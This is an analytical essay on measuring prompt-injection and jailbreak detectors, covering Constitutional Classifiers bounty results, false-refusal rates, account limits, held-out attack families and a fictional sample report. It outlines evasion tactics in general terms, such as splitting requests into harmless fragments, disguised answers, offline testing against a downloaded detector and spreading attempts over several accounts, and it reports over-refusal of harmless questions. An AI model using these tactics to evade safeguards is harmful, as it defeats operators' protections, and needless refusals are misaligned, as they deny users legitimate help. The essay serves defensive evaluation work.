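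Much of the apparent conflict between this result and those of Nasr and colleagues comes from different definitions of success. At least four reports contained an answer to even the hardest question at the half-detail level. If one success by any participant had been enough, as it was in the competition, the attackers would have succeeded on all ten questions.

The stricter definition is reasonable because a person without expertise would need reliable answers at many stages of making a weapon. One partial answer is therefore much less dangerous than a method that always works. Some of the apparent successes may not have been dangerous, because participants often scored points with long answers that contained little useful detail. With prompt injection, by contrast, one success may be enough to make an email assistant leak a password.

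The prototype was robust, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked over 95% of a set of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The human attackers had not targeted this version, however, so the study's best evidence of robustness comes from a different system than its best evidence of adding few refusals.

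### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested robustness and refusals on the same system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Further attacks on the older design had shown that attackers could scatter a request among harmless-looking pieces of text, or have the model disguise its answer. The new *exchange classifier* therefore evaluates the response together with the prompt. A detector that reads only the input can't use the response as evidence.

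Some of the attacks also made the model less useful. On difficult science questions, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. An attacker can therefore get past the detector, which counts as a detector failure, and still get a poor answer.

The table compares four versions. A *high-risk vulnerability* is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and a *universal jailbreak* gets it to answer all eight.

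| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The production version first checks every exchange with a probe on the model's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier and combines the two scores. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on it, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust system they tested.

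The counts are too small to be sure of that ranking. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield on average 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, but one or none about 12% of the time. They would yield no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Finding no universal jailbreak in a bounty programme does not guarantee that a system will withstand the strongest attacks. Participants in the two-stage system's programme found none in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

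### Who pays for the false refusals

A refusal rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, low enough for a busy service. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the earlier 0.38%, but their own version of the previous generation refused only 0.073% of queries. The production version also refused slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Its main practical advantage over them is that it needs less computing power, about an eighth of what the two-stage system uses.

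The average also obscures large differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Claude Fable 5, which has stricter safeguards, switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" Fable later answered the question normally.

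In September 2026, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, although this meant blocking some harmless uses, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust. Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. These figures count all blocks, so they don't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

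### When attackers can lose their accounts

An attack that needs hundreds of attempts may be impossible if the service closes the account after a few. Luo and Han limit the number of queries in their tests, citing cost and the risk of detection. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants received more feedback than real attackers would. Tests that allow many queries and give detailed feedback can therefore overstate the risk to a service that monitors its accounts.

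Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and the service closes an account after three alarms. An attacker with one account fails only if the detector flags the first three attempts. If attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one prompt through is $1-0.95^3$, or 14%, compared with 64% over 20 attempts without the account limit. An attacker with seven accounts has at least 21 attempts and a 66% chance. The limit's protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and whether the service can link accounts that belong to the same person.

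Such a rule also requires a low FPR. At an FPR of 1%, an ordinary user who sends 300 prompts will trigger three false alarms on average, enough to lose the account. At 0.05%, the average is 0.15. Reducing false alarms can therefore make a service more secure by allowing the operator to act on repeated alarms.

Account limits could have stopped many of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, whose search typically needed 21 to 46 queries to defeat a detector protecting Gemini. But if a detector can be downloaded, an attacker can test prompts on a private copy and send only those that pass. These prompts raise no alarms, even if the target model refuses many of them.

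Closing accounts does even less against indirect injections, because the account belongs to the victim. The attacker can place different instructions in many emails or web pages without logging in to the service. The attacker usually gets little feedback, though, so a search that uses every response and detector score may overstate the danger.

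## What a report on a detector should contain

A report on a detector needs at least three results: the detection rate on familiar attacks, the detection rate on attack families left out of training, and the outcome of an attack designed to get past that detector. These can differ by tens of percentage points, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. Researchers and government bodies have recommended most parts of such a report, but no widely used format combines them.

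### What official bodies ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers of advanced models. A developer should state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, list the safeguards, document the evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and explain why all this is sufficient. The institute accepts both red-teaming and tests on existing datasets as evidence, and recommends that third parties collect or review some of it. The principles concern users who try to get harmful help from a model, so they fit indirect injections less well, since the user is usually the victim of those.

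NIST's taxonomy of attacks addresses new attacks more directly. It says that a defence should be judged on unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones, and that researchers who propose a defence should also try to break it, which they often skip because it is slow and difficult. NIST also says trade-offs should be shown together on one plot, since a detector that catches more attacks but raises more false alarms is not necessarily better.

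General guidance on testing models is less helpful here. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asked for comments on a draft guide in early 2026, says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming from the scope of its best-practice document. Fomin notes that OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top vulnerability of language-model applications, but a ranking of risks doesn't include advice on how to split data. The detailed advice on that comes from research papers.

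### The procedure

1. State which new inputs the score is meant to cover, and which attackers. The AI Security Institute asks for this, and defining objectives is also one of the three stages in NIST's draft guide, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).
2. Remove near-duplicates, then group the remaining prompts by parent prompt, template and generator before splitting them. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, removed duplicates both within and across datasets. Goehausen and Sousa group prompts by parent and by textual overlap. Grouping by template and generator goes further than either, but the file names and addresses shared between attack families in the study by King and colleagues show why it is needed.
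3. Choose the model, layer and threshold on training data only, and leave out families within that data too.
4. Report in-domain and held-out results side by side, as Fomin recommends.
5. Give the TPR for each family at a stated FPR such as 1%, point out the worst family, and give the realised FPR on real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend nearly all of this. Shire and Kim's results are a good reason to add an FPR on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.
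6. Repeat the test with other random seeds and, if the detector compares prompts with stored examples, other sets of examples. This also comes from Tehabsim and colleagues.
7. Let someone attack the detector adaptively, and report what the attacker knew, how many queries and attempts were allowed, and how long it took. Both NIST and Nasr and colleagues call for adaptive tests.

A company that downloads a finished detector can't leave attack families out of the detector's training data. It can still do everything that doesn't involve training, and it can test the detector on attacks that appeared after the detector's release, which are the closest substitute for a held-out family.

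### Choosing settings without the test families

The developer chooses settings separately for each test family by repeating the leave-one-family-out procedure within the training families. The settings may differ between test families, which is acceptable because the result measures the whole method of building a detector, including the choice of settings.

The threshold is the easiest setting to get wrong. Goehausen and Sousa are inconsistent about how they chose theirs. In one passage they say they used validation data inside the training set, but in the abstract they say they used the held-out folds, maximising F1 with an FPR of at most 1%. If the abstract is right, they picked the threshold to produce the reported FPR of 1.0%, so that figure is not really a measurement. The bias is probably small, since they fitted a single number to about 3,300 benign prompts.

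The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.20 to 0.65 across the five folds. F1 hardly varied between folds, so the exact threshold evidently matters little for F1 on this data. It matters more for the false positive rate, which was 4.2% at a threshold of 0.5, about four times the 1% limit.

Checking a limit on the false positive rate (FPR) requires a fairly large, separate benign test set. Measuring an FPR of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 independent benign prompts.

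### Separate rates for attacks and benign prompts

Zizzo and colleagues at IBM compared 15 guardrails. They trained four simple detectors and tested them on familiar datasets and on new ones absent from training. Each cell in the table gives the figure for familiar datasets first, then the figure for new ones. The FPRs are calculated from the published precision, TPR and numbers of prompts.

| Detector | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
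|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on single words | 93.8% / 97.9% | 61.8% / 39.6% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| BERT | 98.2% / 96.2% | 91.7% / 74.7% | 0.5% / 3.1% |
| DeBERTa | 99.1% / 96.9% | 96.3% / 91.0% | 0.4% / 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.4% / 97.9% | 85.9% / 75.5% | 0.3% / 1.2% |

A report that gives only accuracy can hide large changes in TPR and FPR. The TPR of the random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by a third on the new datasets, yet its accuracy went up. Attacks made up 16% of the familiar test prompts and only 3.5% of the new ones, so missed attacks lowered accuracy less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only two points while its FPR rose about sevenfold.

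DeBERTa's 91% is a good result for a small model, although some of the new datasets contain popular handwritten jailbreaks like those in the training data. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that such simple classifiers compete with much larger guardrails either because the public data represent the variety of jailbreaks well enough, or because the data are too poor to show the larger guardrails' advantage. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does suggest that every report should include a simple baseline, such as a word-count classifier, on the same split.

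The choice of benign data matters just as much. SmoothLLM is a defence that alters a prompt several times and checks whether the model refuses. It raised many false alarms on BoolQ, a set of ordinary yes-or-no questions. Its developers had not found this weakness in their own tests.

### One attack in a thousand prompts

A detector's precision depends on how rare attacks are. If they make up a share $\pi$ of all prompts, it is

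$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of exactly 1%. That TPR is close to the best average that Tehabsim and colleagues found at a 1% false-alarm budget. The detector catches 400 attacks and raises 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 26 is genuine. The next table shows what happens if the detector improves.

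| TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 400 | 9,990 | 3.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 999 | 28.6% |

Even if the detector caught every attack, there would still be ten false alarms for each real one. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% helps the people reading the alarms much more, though it leaves 600 attacks undetected.

Goehausen and Sousa report a precision of 99.6%, but attacks make up about 73% of their test data. With the same TPR and FPR and one attack per thousand prompts, precision would be about 9%. They chose the 1% FPR limit because, they say, users start to ignore or bypass a detector when false alarms exceed roughly that rate. This seems a reasonable starting point, but the tolerable rate depends on traffic and on what an alarm does. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a check by a second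 model, and more if it blocks a customer's message. A report should therefore give the TPR at several FPRs, so that readers can calculate precision for the share of attacks in their own traffic.

### Twelve families are a small sample

The average TPR over left-out families has two sources of error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of TPR between families, $F$ the number of families and $n$ the number of prompts in each. Let $w$ be the variance of a single detection result within a family, averaged over families. If the families are a random sample, the standard error of the average is

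$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2+w/n}{F}}$$

With 12 families and a standard deviation of 0.30, the first term alone gives a standard error of $0.30/\sqrt{12}\approx 0.087$. For an average TPR near 60%, $w$ would be about 0.15, so the second term adds very little once each family has a few dozen prompts.

| Families | Prompts per family | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 0.088 |
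| 12 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 0.087 |
| 48 | 50 | 2,400 | 0.044 |

Adding families is the only way to reduce the standard error much, and halving it takes four times as many. With 12 families, the 95% interval is about 19 points either side of the average. Pooling 6,000 prompts from the same families and treating them as independent would give an interval of about 1.2 points either side.

A standard deviation of 0.30 is realistic, because the twelve TPRs that Tehabsim and colleagues measured for MTK on Llama-2 at a 5% budget have one of 0.31. The standard error of the mean TPR is 0.089, and treating the three PAP families as one raises it to about 0.10.

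In a report for NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items from accuracy on similar items outside it. The two require different calculations. They recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation. For a detector, such a model would give each family its own effect and estimate how much those effects vary.

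The confidence intervals in most detector studies describe performance on a fixed benchmark. Goehausen and Sousa resample their prompts 10,000 times but keep every source at its original size, so their intervals apply only if future prompts come from the same 16 sources. Tehabsim and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals don't measure performance on unseen strategies. Resampling whole attack families would be a simple improvement, but the resulting intervals would still be optimistic if attackers look for the families a detector handles worst.

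### What an adaptive test should record

NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes a small but well-designed adaptive test of an agent without a separate detector. Red-teamers from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK institute developed new attacks on a random subset of the tasks in one AgentDojo environment, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these rates are out of date, but the design is still useful.

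An attack tuned to a single task may work only on that task, so holding out tasks makes the attackers' result more credible, just as holding out attack families makes a detector's result more credible. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know exactly where the agent is running.

NIST also recommends reporting results separately for each malicious goal. In one set of five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. After 25 attempts, the average rose only to 80%, which suggests that at least one goal was much harder than the rest, but only separate results can show which.

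A detector report should record how long attackers took to succeed, because almost every system fails eventually. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute tested, so a pass-or-fail result would not have distinguished between them, but the effort needed did. For some kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as they needed for the other. Hours are comparable only between attackers of similar skill, so a detector report should also describe the attackers.

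A report should also give both rates from the *SoK* survey by Wang and colleagues: the share of attacks that pass the detector and the share that also produce a harmful response. The survey also recommends reporting the added delay and memory use, which can determine whether a company keeps a detector switched on. Both vary widely. The guardrails Zizzo and colleagues compared needed between 91 megabytes and 26 gigabytes of memory.

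Developers often leave out the adaptive test. Goehausen and Sousa defer it to future work, and Tehabsim and colleagues limit their study to published attacks. The omission matters less in the second study, because a detector that misses published attacks already has a known serious weakness. A high score on published attacks is much harder to interpret without an adaptive test.

### A sample report

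The following report is fictional. All its numbers are invented to show the format and to be consistent with one another.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Fine-tuned text classifier, version of 1 October |
| Intended coverage | English jailbreaks typed into a general chatbot, including new methods; no indirect injections |
| Data | 6,000 attacks in 12 families and 40,000 benign prompts, after removing near-duplicates |
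| Grouping | By parent prompt, template and generator |
| Settings and threshold | Chosen on training data with families left out; threshold set for a 1% FPR on real users' prompts from August |
| TPR, families in training | 94% |
| TPR, families left out | 58% on average, 95% interval 39–77% |
| TPR for each left-out family | 93, 92, 88, 82, 75, 68, 60, 50, 38, 24, 14 and 12% |
| Worst family | Requests translated into rare languages, 12% |
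| Word-count baseline, families left out | 41% on average |
| Realised FPR, real users in September | 1.6% |
| Realised FPR, harmless prompts about security | 11% |
| Ten random seeds | Average TPR on left-out families 53–61%; worst family 3–29% |
| Adaptive attack | Two experienced testers, 20 hours each, with access to the detector's scores and up to 500 queries per goal |
| Adaptive result | 9 of 40 goals achieved within 10 queries and 31 within 500; 36 within 500 without the detector |
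| Delay | Median 40 milliseconds, 95th percentile 180 |
| Next assessment | January, or after any confirmed new attack method |

The 58% average is a poor forecast for any particular new attack. A quarter of the left-out families had a TPR below 25%, so the detector could miss most attacks that use the next popular method. The word-count baseline reached 41%, which suggests that much of the detection relies on vocabulary. When testers could see its scores, the detector prevented only five of the 36 goals they could otherwise achieve, though a tighter query limit would have helped.

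The realised FPR also changes the workload. At 1.6%, a million prompts would bring about 16,000 false alarms instead of the planned 10,000.

A report should list its seeds separately, because a fixed seed makes a result repeatable but not necessarily typical. Goehausen and Sousa derive every random step from one seed, so others with the same code and data can reproduce their figures but can't see how much those figures depend on the seed. For detectors with a reference set, Tehabsim and colleagues found that the differences between sets did not always exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts. Wide variation in results across seeds is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the reference set caused the variation.

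### Which score should be the headline

Goehausen and Sousa use row-wise folds for their headline result and grouped folds as a check. There is a reasonable case for this, because a company ships a detector trained on every family it has. No held-out score describes that detector exactly, since each score comes from a version trained on less data.

The case for putting held-out results first is that readers will probably take the headline as a forecast. Fomin asks for both, and that seems right, because the better detector can depend on the share of attacks that will come from new families. Suppose one detector catches 95% of known attacks and 50% of new ones, while another catches 85% and 70%. If a share $\lambda$ of future attacks is new, their expected TPRs are

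$$0.95-0.45\lambda\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.85-0.15\lambda$$

The second detector is better when $\lambda$ exceeds one third. Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, and it may rise if attackers learn that the detector stops the old methods. A buyer with only one of the two scores couldn't do this calculation.

A developer can make the headline score on held-out attack families look better by defining the families narrowly. The report should therefore list the families and state which related families stayed in the training data when each one was held out.

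### Public or private test data

Private test data avoid the contamination that can affect public sets, but readers can't check the results. Lakera, a security company, advertises an FPR of 0.1% to 0.2% for its detector. According to Goehausen and Sousa, who sell a competing product, this figure comes from Lakera's internal benchmark and a detector calibrated for each customer. It may be accurate for those customers, but outsiders can't compare it with a figure from public data.

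A third party can hold the data instead. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that NIST started in July 2026 to test models on data their developers can't see in advance. It begins with models that read images as well as text, so it doesn't yet help buyers of prompt detectors. The same arrangement could work for detectors if the organiser keeps adding new attacks and limits how often each developer can submit. Otherwise developers could use their scores to gradually tune their detectors to the hidden data.

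Until then, it is probably best to report both kinds of result. A developer can publish the labelling rules and a random sample of the private prompts, then release the whole set when a newer one replaces it. Outsiders could then check old claims, even if they can't check the latest.

### The cost of training once per family

Leaving out each of 12 families in turn takes 12 training runs instead of five. Choosing the settings properly takes far more runs, because each of the 12 rounds needs 11 inner runs for every setting considered. Comparing 16 settings therefore takes 2,112 runs before the 12 final ones.

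Cross-validation is practical for probes because the slow step, running the language model to collect its activations, only has to happen once. A developer can store the activations and refit only a small classifier for each fold. Fomin still capped most datasets at 10,000 prompts to keep the collection step manageable. A fine-tuned detector needs full training for every fold. Guardrails that need no training can still take a lot of compute to run, which is partly why Zizzo and colleagues tested on at most 2,000 prompts per dataset.

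The developer can do fewer training runs by dividing the 12 families into four groups of three and leaving out one group at a time, with the same groups for the inner comparison. Comparing 16 settings then takes 192 inner runs and four final ones. Each final detector trains on nine families instead of 11, so the measured TPR on new families will probably be slightly too low. That error is likely to be much smaller than the one from choosing settings on familiar attacks. Using fewer prompts per family reduces computation further, with almost no loss of precision.
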